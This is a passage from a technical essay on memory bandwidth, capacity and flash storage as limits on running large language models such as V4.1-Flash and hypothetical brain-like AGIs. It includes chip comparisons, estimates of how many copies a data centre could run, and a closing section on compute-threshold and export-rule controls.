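$$\text{delay} + \frac{\text{bytes to fetch}}{\text{bandwidth}} \le \text{time until the layer needs them}.$$

The delay is the wait before any data arrives, and it is the same for one row as for a thousand. The read-frequency test leaves it out because delay hardly matters when a chip streams its own memory in order.

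Huang and Liu measured all of these quantities for V4.1-Flash on four Nvidia H200s serving 128 conversations at once. The first table has a tight deadline, because the second layer needs its rows about 0.3 milliseconds after the step starts. The fifteenth layer needs the other table's rows after about 9.3 milliseconds. A row takes up 264 bytes, so for each table the bytes to fetch are

$$128 \times 24 \times 264 \approx 0.81\text{ MB}.$$

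A 64 GB/s link can move 0.81 MB from host memory in about 0.013 milliseconds. In practice, gathering thousands of scattered rows took 0.02 to 0.16 milliseconds, which meets both deadlines.

A solid-state drive reads in pages of 4,096 bytes, so fetching a single row wastes about 94% of what the drive reads. Each of the four processors needs roughly 700 pages per table. Huang and Liu found that a read took about 0.30 milliseconds plus 3.05 microseconds per page, or about 2.4 milliseconds for 700 pages. That is well within the later deadline but far too slow for the earlier one. More drives would shorten the per-page time, but the fixed delay of 0.30 milliseconds alone takes up all the time before the earlier deadline.

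The measured slowdowns, relative to keeping both tables in host memory, agree with this calculation. The cache uses about 1 GB of the processors' own memory.

| Where the tables are | Slowdown, software agents | Slowdown, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer's in host memory, fifteenth layer's on a drive | None | None |
| Both on one drive | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Both on one drive, cache for the fifteenth layer only | 4.9% | 7.1% |
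| Both on one drive, cache split evenly | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Both on four drives, cache split evenly | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Both in another server's memory | None | None |

Caching the most popular rows is about equally easy for both tables, but it does little good for the fifteenth layer, because those rows would have arrived in time anyway. Under the five-minute rule, where to keep data depends on how often a program needs it, but for these tables, how soon the program needs it matters more.

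Moving both tables to drives cut the host memory that the serving software used by 85%. On a server short of space for KV caches, Huang and Liu used the freed memory for the caches of paused conversations, and the server's output rose by 36%.

*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had found an even tighter deadline. Its 64-layer example model takes 3.6 milliseconds per step and reads a table at the second layer, which leaves only 56 microseconds to fetch the data. The tables would need just 0.7 GB a second on average, so the paper concluded that the problem is delay rather than bandwidth. That is right for the average, but the reads come in bursts. With 256 users, each burst is 1.3 MB, and delivering it within 56 microseconds takes 23 GB a second. A 64 GB/s link could do that, but the 12.5 GB/s network the paper also mentions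 would need twice the time available, even with no delay.

Ma and colleagues also found that reading from another server over an ordinary fast network took far too long. Huang and Liu saw no slowdown, but their first window was about five times as long, and their software read the remote memory more directly. Ma and colleagues recommend *CXL*, a newer kind of link that lets several servers share a pool of memory and read it almost as quickly as their own. In a test that imitated the lookups on an existing 8-billion-weight model, using the pool instead of local memory reduced output by 0.4%.

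For a single user the amount of data is tiny, so only the delay matters. With eight conversations, V4.1-Flash took 11 milliseconds per step, and reading the first table from a drive added 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds, or about 5%. Neither a cache nor more drives could remove that delay.

A 5% slowdown is acceptable if the model otherwise wouldn't run. Huang and Liu describe a compressed version of the model Qwen3.8 that takes up about 133 GB, including a 52 GB lookup table. This version is too big for Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine whose processors share 128 GB of memory. With the table on the machine's drive, the model loads, and it generates about 20 tokens a second for one user. *Hibana* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for machines of this kind, keeping recently used rows in memory and the rest on the drive.

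### How unevenly the rows are used

Each of V4.1-Flash's tables has 384 million rows, but the model uses only a few rows heavily at any time. Huang and Liu simulated a cache of the million most recently used rows, or 0.26% of a table. When the model worked as a software agent, 74% of its lookups were for rows in the cache. Enlarging the cache to 5% of the table raised that share only to 86–89%. Most of the remaining lookups were for sequences that hadn't come up before, such as new file names.

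The most used rows differ from task to task. Huang and Liu tried replacing the changing cache with a fixed list of a million rows. A list drawn from the same kind of work covered 51% of lookups, and a public list drawn from general assistant conversations covered 29%. This fits Byrnes's picture of a mind in which a small part of memory is active and that part changes with the subject.

Caching works less well for ordinary conversation. In chat, the million-row cache covered only 35% of lookups, and a cache of 5% of the table covered less than half. Conversations range more widely than a programming task, so an AGI that talks to people might have to read from slower memory much more often than one that writes software.

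### Why experts are harder to move

V4.1-Flash uses only six of the 384 experts in each layer for a token. The router selects those six from the output of the previous layer, so if unused experts were kept in host memory, the computer couldn't identify which ones to fetch until that output was ready.

Experts are also much bigger than table rows. They hold nearly all of the 307 GB outside the tables, and one token uses a sixty-fourth of them, or about 4.8 GB. Moving that much data over a 64 GB/s link takes 75 milliseconds, so a single user would get at most 13 tokens a second if none of the needed experts were already on the chip. The same token needs about 13 KB from the two tables, nearly 400,000 times less.

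The gap is wider with many users, because together they need almost every expert. Huang and Liu calculate that four such links would take 1.2 seconds to deliver the whole model for one step, while the steps they measured took 11 to 43 milliseconds with the weights already in fast memory.

A cache helps less with experts than with table rows. *Accelerating Offloading-Based MoE Inference by Interleaving Concurrent Requests* (2026) reports that, with eight users of a 35-billion-weight model, a cache of 30% of the experts held 54% of those the next layer needed. This is partly due to how models are trained. DeepSeek, for example, adjusts the router during training to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which keeps the chips equally busy but leaves few heavily used experts to cache.

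Even rare misses cause significant delays. *SeqMoE* (2026) describes a system that kept about 45% of the experts on the chip and predicted which others it would need so well that only 3.25% of the needed experts were missing. Waiting for those still took more time than any other part of managing the experts.

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to guess which experts will be needed next and fetch them early. *WiSP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Keeping recently used experts on the card made the model up to twice as fast as fetching whole layers. Guessing added little for a single user and sometimes slowed the model down, because the link was already full and every wrong guess delayed an expert the model needed. *DALI* (2026) also reports that existing prediction methods gained little on PCs because of wrong guesses.

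By contrast, *SpecPrefetch* (2026) found that guessing sped up a model on a small device, and that it helped more when storage was slow to respond. The experiment varied the storage delay but not the competition for bandwidth. The results are therefore compatible, because guessing can hide a delay only when the link has spare bandwidth.

Another remedy is to change which experts the model uses. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) favours experts that are already on the card or being loaded onto it, if the router was likely to pick them anyway. This reduces fetches, but the model no longer uses exactly the experts it learned to use, so its answers can change.

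### Which kind of lookup an AGI would make

The designs differ in how early the computer can determine what to fetch and how much it has to fetch. The memory layer that Lin and colleagues used for learning new facts lies between the others, because it searches its slots partway through a step but reads only 128 of them per token.

| What the model fetches | When the choice is available | Amount |
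|---|---|---|
| Rows of V4.1-Flash's tables | Before the step starts | 13 KB per token |
| Slots of Lin and colleagues' memory layer | Partway through the step | 262 KB per token |
| Blocks from Apple's largest bank | Before the answer starts | 306 MB per question |
| Experts in V4.1-Flash | At every layer | 4.8 GB per token, less what is cached |

A brain-like AGI would probably choose what to fetch from memory only shortly before it needed it. Bob remembers the drawing because of an idea he has just had, and no formula applied to the last three words he heard would have found it. So the AGI couldn't rely on Engram's method of fetching everything in advance.

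Choosing late what to fetch is tolerable if the amount is small. In the earlier example of a similarity search in a 100 GB store, the card could keep the 10 MB of group averages in its own memory and fetch only the ten closest groups, or 100 MB, from host memory. The fetch takes about 3 milliseconds at 32 GB a second, so a 50-millisecond step has time for about 16 such searches, each depending on the previous result. The card could do nearly 500 if the groups were in its own memory. An AGI could therefore keep most of its knowledge off the card if it needed only a handful of searches per step, but not if it needed hundreds.

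Byrnes's hypothesis store is a harder case. If it accounts for about 1% of the bytes the AGI moves, or 2 GB a second, the link has plenty of bandwidth. But drives read whole pages. If the AGI needed single bytes scattered over 100 TB, the drives would have to read about 8 TB a second to deliver 2 GB of useful data. The AGI would need to keep related hypotheses together, as Apple's system does with facts on the same subject, so that most of each page was useful. It would also have to write back updated credences. None of these experiments tests that, because the banks and tables in these models never change while the model is in use.

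### Whether reasoning can do without the knowledge

How much fast memory an AGI needs depends on how small its constantly used core can be. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed building a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion weights that trades as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for ability. At 16-bit precision, 4 billion weights take up 8 GB, which fits on any high-end gaming card.

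Factual knowledge can be separated fairly well from a model's other abilities. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained Engram model, it kept only 29–44% of its earlier score on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Apple's results fit this pattern, since choosing the right block added about four percentage points on specific knowledge and less than one on common knowledge.

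Moving rare facts out of the core may also improve it. Apple's 410-million-weight anchor scored 55.5% on common knowledge with only the general block, compared with 53.2% for a regular model trained on the same amount of text. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that the anchor had more room for common knowledge because the bank stored the rare facts. They call the result preliminary, and the general block also gave the anchor about 12% more weights.

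None of this shows that reasoning separates as well. A reading test supplies the facts in the passage, so a model can pass it without knowing much. Apple's common-knowledge tests don't cover mathematics or programming, and its team left improvements in reasoning to future work. Cheng and colleagues reported only the two extremes because a model trained with a table behaves unpredictably without it, and tests that mix several abilities gave noisy results.

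Their comparison of whole models complicates the picture. They trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same text, one with experts only and one with 5.7 billion of its weights in a table. If the table were just a store of facts, it should have helped most with trivia. It helped more with reasoning:

| Test | Experts only | With a table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 1.9 |
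| PopQA (facts about less famous subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 3.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 2.4 |

According to Cheng and colleagues, this happens because the table saves the early layers from having to piece together familiar phrases, so the model gets to the difficult part of the problem sooner. In their measurements, the fifth layer of the model with a table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one.

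On that explanation, the reasoning takes place in the core, as Karpathy's proposal requires. But although any one row of the table is rarely used, the model reads some rows for every token, even when it isn't answering a question about facts. Removing the table would leave the core with worse reasoning as well as less knowledge.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who has written in favour of a cognitive core, says the main argument against it is that reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. V4.1-Flash gives that argument some support. DeepSeek reports that the model matches the best open models in mathematics and competitive programming but trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, despite having 196 billion weights in lookup tables. The tables may hold the wrong kind of knowledge, since they store what short phrases mean rather than how the ideas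 in a field relate to each other. The core may also be too small, and DeepSeek's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Karpathy himself sees an obstacle in how models learn. In a 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, he says that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A model that learns to think from web text also has to absorb many facts. He expects models to get larger before they get smaller, because large models will have to help rewrite the text into a form that small ones can learn from.

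That would delay a small core, but it wouldn't count against Byrnes's estimate, which is for an AGI that people have already made efficient. Reasoning that draws on broad knowledge at every step would count against the estimate, because an AGI that reasoned this way could have a small core and still need more than the 1.6 GB per step that a gaming PC's link can deliver.

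## What present and coming chips could run

Data-centre servers have a much faster link to host memory than a gaming PC does. In Nvidia's newest design, two Rubin processors share a host chip with up to 1.5 TB of memory, and Nvidia rates the link at 1.8 TB a second. If that counts both directions, as such ratings usually do, the processors can fetch 0.9 TB a second, nearly 30 times what an RTX 4090 can fetch from its PC. A mind that takes 20 steps a second could fetch 45 GB from host memory at each step.

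The processors also have far more fast memory of their own. In the table, the RTX 5090 is the 2025 successor to the RTX 4090 gaming card, and the TPU 8i is a Google chip for running models rather than training them. The WSE-3 is Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, which keeps its data in *SRAM*, the very fast memory that other chips use only for their small caches.

| Chip | Peak compute (1e15 operations a second) | Bandwidth (TB a second) | Capacity (GB) | Full reads a second |
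|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.66 (16-bit) | 1.0 | 24 | 42 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.84 (16-bit) | 1.8 | 32 | 56 |
| H100 | 1.0 (16-bit) | 3.35 | 80 | 42 |
| B200 | 2.25 (16-bit) | 8.0 | 192 | 42 |
| Rubin | 4.0 (16-bit), 35 (4-bit) | 19.2 | 288 | 67 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 (4-bit) | 8.6 | 288 | 30 |
| WSE-3 | 125 (16-bit) | 21,000 | 44 | 480,000 |

The compute figures are only roughly comparable, because some makers count operations on zeros that the chip skips. By counting those operations, Nvidia also advertises 50 for Rubin at 4-bit precision. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gave Nvidia's bandwidth figure for Rubin as 22 TB a second, but Nvidia now lists 19.2.

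The TPU 8i's figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Google has since announced the TPU 8i Max, which puts two of these chips in one package. Tom's Hardware calculates its bandwidth as about 17.2 TB a second in *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Google hasn't stated its capacity, but if each chip keeps its 288 GB, the full-read rate stays at 30 times a second.

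### What has grown fastest

Over the long run, compute has grown faster than memory bandwidth and capacity. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit compute of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Between the second and seventh generations of Google's TPUs, 16-bit compute grew 50-fold, while bandwidth and capacity each grew about 12-fold.

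Bandwidth and capacity have kept pace with each other because both depend on *HBM*, or high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory dies stacked beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list six generations of it. From the first, in 2013, to HBM4, in 2026, the bandwidth of a stack rose from 128 to 2,048 GB a second and its maximum capacity from 4 to 64 GB, a 16-fold increase in each. A full stack could therefore be read about 30 times a second in both generations, and 18 to 36 times in those between, with no trend. An AGI would need far fewer chips with HBM4 than with the first generation, but the read frequency above which bandwidth, rather than capacity, is the limit has hardly changed.

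Specifications grew less evenly from the B200 to Rubin. Compute for training in 4-bit numbers grew by a factor of 3.5, bandwidth by 2.4, 16-bit compute by 1.8 and capacity by 1.5. Relative to compute, Rubin therefore has less bandwidth than the B200 for programs that use 4-bit numbers, but more for those that need 16-bit numbers. At 16-bit precision, the ridge point fell from 281 operations per byte to 208. Capacity grew least, so it becomes a limit before bandwidth in more cases on Rubin than on the B200.

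Cannell gives a geometric reason why bandwidth lags behind compute. On a flat chip, the number of arithmetic units grows with the area, but data from outside comes in over the edges. A chip twice as long and twice as wide has four times the area but only twice the edge length, so each arithmetic unit gets half as much data. In a solid object like a brain, computation can grow with the volume, but data exchange with the outside grows only with the surface area.

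The argument applies only to data that comes from outside. A synapse stores the data it uses, and SRAM can store data beside the arithmetic unit that uses it. Engineers can also stack memory directly on top of a processor, so the connections cover the whole area instead of just the edges. Ma and Patterson consider this promising, but the stack has less surface for removing heat. They suggest running the arithmetic units more slowly, which has little effect on overall speed when the chip is waiting for memory anyway.

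### Three systems on three chips

The chip test from the first section needs an estimate of what each system demands at human speed.

The first system has a 100 GB active belief store, the size in Byrnes's revised estimate, and reads all of it 20 times a second. The second is Cannell's brain-like network, which reads its 1e14 bytes once a second on average. Both do 1e14 operations a second.

The third is DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an example of a large mixture of experts. Nobody has defined human speed for a language model, so the calculation uses the earlier figure of 333 tokens a second, the speed a model that reasons in writing would need to keep up with a mathematician. Apart from its lookup tables, which can stay in host memory, V4.1-Flash takes up 307 GB and uses 2.9% of that, or 8.9 GB, for each token.

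| System at human speed | Operations a second | Bytes read a second | Bytes stored | Read frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active belief store | 1e14 | 2 TB | 100 GB | 20 |
| Brain-like network | 1e14 | 100 TB | 100 TB | 1 |
| V4.1-Flash | 1.1e13 | 3 TB | 307 GB | 9.7 |

The next table gives the number of chips each system needs, with the binding constraint in brackets.

| System | Speed | Rubin | TPU 8i | WSE-3 |
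|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active belief store | Human | 1 (capacity) | 1 (capacity) | 3 (capacity) |
| Active belief store | 50 times human | 6 (bandwidth) | 12 (bandwidth) | 3 (capacity) |
| Brain-like network | Human | 348 (capacity) | 348 (capacity) | 2,273 (capacity) |
| Brain-like network | 50 times human | 348 (capacity) | 582 (bandwidth) | 2,273 (capacity) |
| V4.1-Flash | Human | 2 (capacity) | 2 (capacity) | 7 (capacity) |
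| V4.1-Flash | 50 times human | 8 (bandwidth) | 18 (bandwidth) | 7 (capacity) |

At human speed, capacity is the limit in every case. One Rubin can hold the 100 GB store and leave nearly two-thirds of its memory free, while the same store would need five RTX 4090s. The brain-like network would need 348 Rubins, or about five of Nvidia's 72-processor racks, instead of 4,200 RTX 4090s.

Rubin and the TPU 8i have the same memory capacity, so holding the brain-like network would take 348 of either chip. Running it at 50 times human speed requires reading each byte 50 times a second. Rubin can read its whole memory 67 times a second, so 348 chips are also enough to run the network at that speed. The TPU 8i can read its memory only 30 times a second, so the owner would have to buy 234 more chips for their bandwidth.

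Compute isn't the limit anywhere in the table. It comes closest with the active belief store at 50 times human speed, which needs 1.25 Rubins for arithmetic at 16-bit precision and 5.2 for bandwidth. If the same store needed 32-bit numbers, compute would be the limit and it would take 39 chips, because Rubin does only 1.3e14 32-bit operations a second.

For V4.1-Flash, the figures at 50 times human speed are too optimistic because they leave out synchronisation. The model would have to write about 16,700 tokens a second, or one every 60 microseconds. Eight Rubins take 58 microseconds just to read the weights. The model has 40 layers, and Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer. At 0.2 microseconds per exchange, communication adds 24 microseconds, so about 13 Rubins would be needed to finish in time. If each exchange took 1.5 microseconds, as in a large group of chips, communication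 alone would limit the model to about 5,600 tokens a second, however many chips it used.

Davies and colleagues conclude that going beyond 10,000 tokens a second for one user will take smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. V4.1-Flash works somewhat like a smaller model because it reads so few of its weights. Chip designers are also trying to reduce the delay between chips. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the TPU 8i's network cuts the longest route between chips in a group of 1,024 from 16 hops in the older layout to seven.

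Some current models are much bigger. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2's weights take up 1.0 TB and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's take up 795 GB at the precision in which their developers release them. Just holding the weights would take four Rubins for Kimi K2 and three for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Faster memory: HBM4 and SRAM

HBM4 eases both limits, but it is expensive. It has twice as many data pins as its predecessor, HBM3E, and Ma and Patterson put its maximum bandwidth per stack about 60% higher and its maximum capacity a third higher. The capacity of memory dies used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten. Makers have therefore raised HBM's capacity largely by stacking more dies, and taller stacks are harder to manufacture.

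Chips that use SRAM gain bandwidth but lose capacity. Running the active belief store at 50 times human speed would take three Cerebras wafers or six Rubins. The 2,273 wafers needed to hold the brain-like network could run it at nearly half a million times human speed if bandwidth were the only limit.

Cannell wrote that investors had wasted a lot of money on start-ups that promised to avoid the von Neumann bottleneck by filling a chip with SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of two of these start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, and that both had to add ordinary memory outside the chip.

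The market for SRAM-based chips has since improved. In May 2026, Stratechery quoted a report that Cerebras was about to raise the price range for its stock-market listing because of strong demand. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin, and projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt on models with a trillion weights. That is a seller's forecast, but it suggests that systems could use SRAM for speed and HBM for capacity. Davies and colleagues found that designs based on SRAM alone can give one user very high speeds, while those based on *DRAM*, the memory in HBM and in ordinary PCs, produce more per dollar and per watt.

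### High-bandwidth flash

If an AGI lacks memory capacity, *high-bandwidth flash* is a more direct remedy. It uses the kind of memory found in solid-state drives, but stacks the dies beside the processor and reads thousands of small sections at once. Ma and Patterson compare a 512 GB stack of it with a 48 GB stack of HBM4. Both would deliver about 1.6 TB a second. The flash stack would hold over ten times as much, but the processor could read all of it only about three times a second, compared with 34 times for the HBM4 stack.

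In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing seven or all eight of a processor's HBM4 stacks with flash, which raised its memory from 288 GB to between 3,600 and 4,100 GB. They simulated running two language models with about 400 billion weights each, one dense and one a mixture of experts, and allowed a tenth of a second per token.

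Each model needed at least four processors with HBM4 but only one with flash. In most cases, that single flash processor served more users than each processor in a group of eight with HBM4. In servers with eight processors, flash raised the number of users per processor by 1.3 to 5.3 times. The gains were largest with long conversations, whose caches use the most memory.

Those results assume that the flash can be read as fast as HBM, which existing products can't match. When the team based the simulation on flash already on the market, each stack delivered only 0.35 TB a second. The servers then often handled fewer users than with HBM4 and left up to 95% of their flash unused, because the processor couldn't have read more data in the time allowed. Extra capacity is useful only if the owner can accept reading it infrequently, so the benefits of flash grew when Son and colleagues relaxed the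 speed requirement.

Flash is harder to write to than to read from. In the simulation, it writes at about 1% of the speed at which it reads. It also wears out, with each block lasting about 100,000 rounds of erasing and rewriting. A language model keeps adding to its KV caches, and Son and colleagues found that storing these in flash would far exceed that limit over three years in most cases.

Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *FlashAccel*. They calculate from DeepSeek's published traffic that each processor writes 23 to 27 TB of cache a day, while 1 TB of flash can absorb 55 TB a day for five years. In their simulation, adding six stacks of flash to a processor raised its output by an average of 2.49 times.

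Much of the disagreement comes from differences in cache size. The larger Llama 3, one of the models Son and colleagues tested, stores about 250 KB per token in 8-bit numbers, while DeepSeek-R1 stores 69 KB. Son and colleagues also assume that the servers are always full. V4.1-Flash's cache is so small that the same DeepSeek traffic would write only about 0.3 TB a day in the prompt-reading cluster, not counting the window of recent tokens. If other developers compress their caches as far, wear from writing them will no longer be a serious objection.

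Oliveira and colleagues avoid the question by keeping the caches in HBM and using flash only for weights, which never change while the model runs. To stay within 50 milliseconds per token, their simulated system needed on average 3.1 times fewer processors than one with HBM alone.

Twenty-five of Son's all-flash processors could hold the brain-like network, compared with 348 Rubins, but supplying enough bandwidth to run it would take 32. Flash delivers whole pages of 4,096 bytes, so even with each neuron's 1,000 one-byte connections stored side by side, three-quarters of each page would be wasted. That raises the bandwidth needed from 100 to about 400 TB a second.

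However, reading also wears flash out, because repeated reads slowly disturb nearby cells. According to Oliveira and colleagues, the system must rewrite a block after 100,000 to a million reads. In the brain-like network, a block of 1,024 pages would get about 4,000 reads a second, so it would need rewriting every half minute to every four minutes. By these figures, the flash would reach 100,000 rewrites in between a month and a year, even if the network never learned anything.

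Byrnes's hypothesis store would suit flash better. It is just as big, but he guesses that the system would rarely consult it. Slow writing would matter less if the system collected its changes in ordinary memory and wrote them out together. If the system rewrote the entire store once an hour, it would take 11 years to reach 100,000 rewrites.

### Computing where the data is

Another way to shorten the distance data travels between memory and processor is to build small processors into the memory dies. Ma and Patterson call this *processing-in-memory* and distinguish it from *processing-near-memory*, which puts the two on separate dies that sit close together. They estimate that processing-in-memory delivers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, and processing-near-memory two to five times.

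Processing-in-memory and processing-near-memory both mainly relieve bandwidth. Processing-in-memory actually reduces capacity, because the arithmetic units take up space that could store data. It is also hard to program. Each small processor reaches only its own bank of 32 to 64 MB, so programmers have to cut a model into thousands of pieces that rarely need to communicate. With processing-near-memory, a piece can be about 1,000 times larger. Ma and Patterson therefore prefer processing-near-memory for data centres, though they think processing-in-memory might work on phones, which run small models for one user. Davies and colleagues also judged processing-in-memory uncompetitive for serving models at large scale.

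A brain-like network might be easier to divide, since many of a neuron's connections are to neurons nearby. People who talk about imitating the brain usually mean this sort of hardware. Cannell was excited about it around 2010, but later wrote that it still seemed about a decade away. At human speed, though, his network is limited by capacity on all the chips in the table, so it would need 348 Rubins even if each had more bandwidth. More bandwidth would help with energy use, and with running the network much faster than a person thinks.

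### What memory costs

Price trends favour designs that use fast memory sparingly. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of ordinary DRAM, by contrast, fell from 2022 to 2025 to 0.54 times its earlier level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth.

In 2026, unexpected demand pushed up the prices of every kind of memory and storage. Ma and Patterson describe a global shortage of mainstream memory devices, which they think high-bandwidth flash could relieve. They expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long term. If they are right, keeping knowledge that isn't in use out of HBM will become more worthwhile, and a system that needs all of its knowledge at every step will become relatively more expensive to run.

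For the 100 TB network, the savings could be large even without flash. A rack of 72 Rubins has 20.7 TB of HBM and up to 54 TB of host memory, so two racks could hold the whole network, while using HBM alone would take five. About 59 TB of the network would be in host memory, and at human speed the processors would have to fetch about that much every second. Nvidia's ratings for the links add up to 130 TB a second for two racks, or 65 in each direction, so the network would just about run if the reads were perfectly efficient, which scattered reads of single synapses would not be.

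### Counting copies

People often estimate how many AIs a data centre could run by dividing its computing power by the amount one AI needs, which is accurate only if computing power is the limiting factor.

Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubins. Together they can do 1.6e20 operations a second at 16-bit precision, hold 12,000 TB in HBM and read 800,000 TB a second. If each copy needs its own memory, the three limits give very different numbers of copies at human speed:

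| System | Copies by compute | Copies by bandwidth | Copies by capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active belief store | 1.6 million | 400,000 | 120,000 |
| Brain-like network | 1.6 million | 8,000 | 120 |
| V4.1-Flash | 15 million | 270,000 | 39,000 |

The true number in each row is the smallest one. A forecast based on compute would be 13 times too high for the active belief store and 13,000 times too high for the brain-like network. It would also overstate how fast one copy could think. A single Rubin has enough compute to run the active belief store at 40 times human speed, but only enough bandwidth to run it at just under 10 times.

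Suppose instead that the copies on a chip share one 100 GB store, work in step and keep 1 GB of private changes each. One Rubin has the compute for 40 copies, which together take up 140 GB and read 2.8 TB a second, well within the chip's memory capacity and bandwidth. Compute is now the limit, and the data centre can run 1.6 million copies, matching the result of the simple division. If each copy kept 10 GB of its own, only 18 would fit on a chip, and the total would fall to 720,000.

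Clones of the brain-like network gain less from sharing, because each copy uses a different 1% of the synapses at each update. If their thoughts are unrelated, 110 copies together need about two-thirds of the network 100 times a second, which uses all the bandwidth of the 348 chips that hold it. The data centre could then run about 12,500 copies, a hundred times as many as without sharing, but still less than a hundredth of the number its compute could support. The real number would be lower, since each copy also needs memory for the state of its own neurons.

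A forecaster has to guess how AGIs will learn as well as how much arithmetic they will do, because copies that each change all their weights can't share a single set.

### Limits set by law

Attempts to control AGI through its hardware have the same problem. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's suggested threshold of 15,840 trillion operations a second, which doesn't cover memory. It would take four Rubins to exceed that threshold at 16-bit precision, but only one at 4-bit precision.

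Three Rubins have 864 GB of fast memory, enough for eight separate active belief stores but less than a hundredth of the brain-like network. So if Cannell is right about what an AGI needs, this threshold would keep small owners from running one mainly because their few chips have too little memory. High-bandwidth flash or a large amount of host memory would weaken that protection, since an owner can add either without adding compute.

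American export rules already depend partly on memory bandwidth. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of HBM that delivers more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre. In January 2026, it agreed to consider licences case by case for AI chips with less than 6,500 GB a second of memory bandwidth, if their computing performance is also below a set limit. The H100 is below that bandwidth limit, while the B200 and Rubin are above it.

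A bandwidth limit on each chip mainly affects how fast a mind can run. Despite the H100's lower bandwidth, two of them can hold a 100 GB store and have more than three times the bandwidth needed to run it at human speed. At 50 times human speed, the same store would need 30 H100s, compared with six Rubins.
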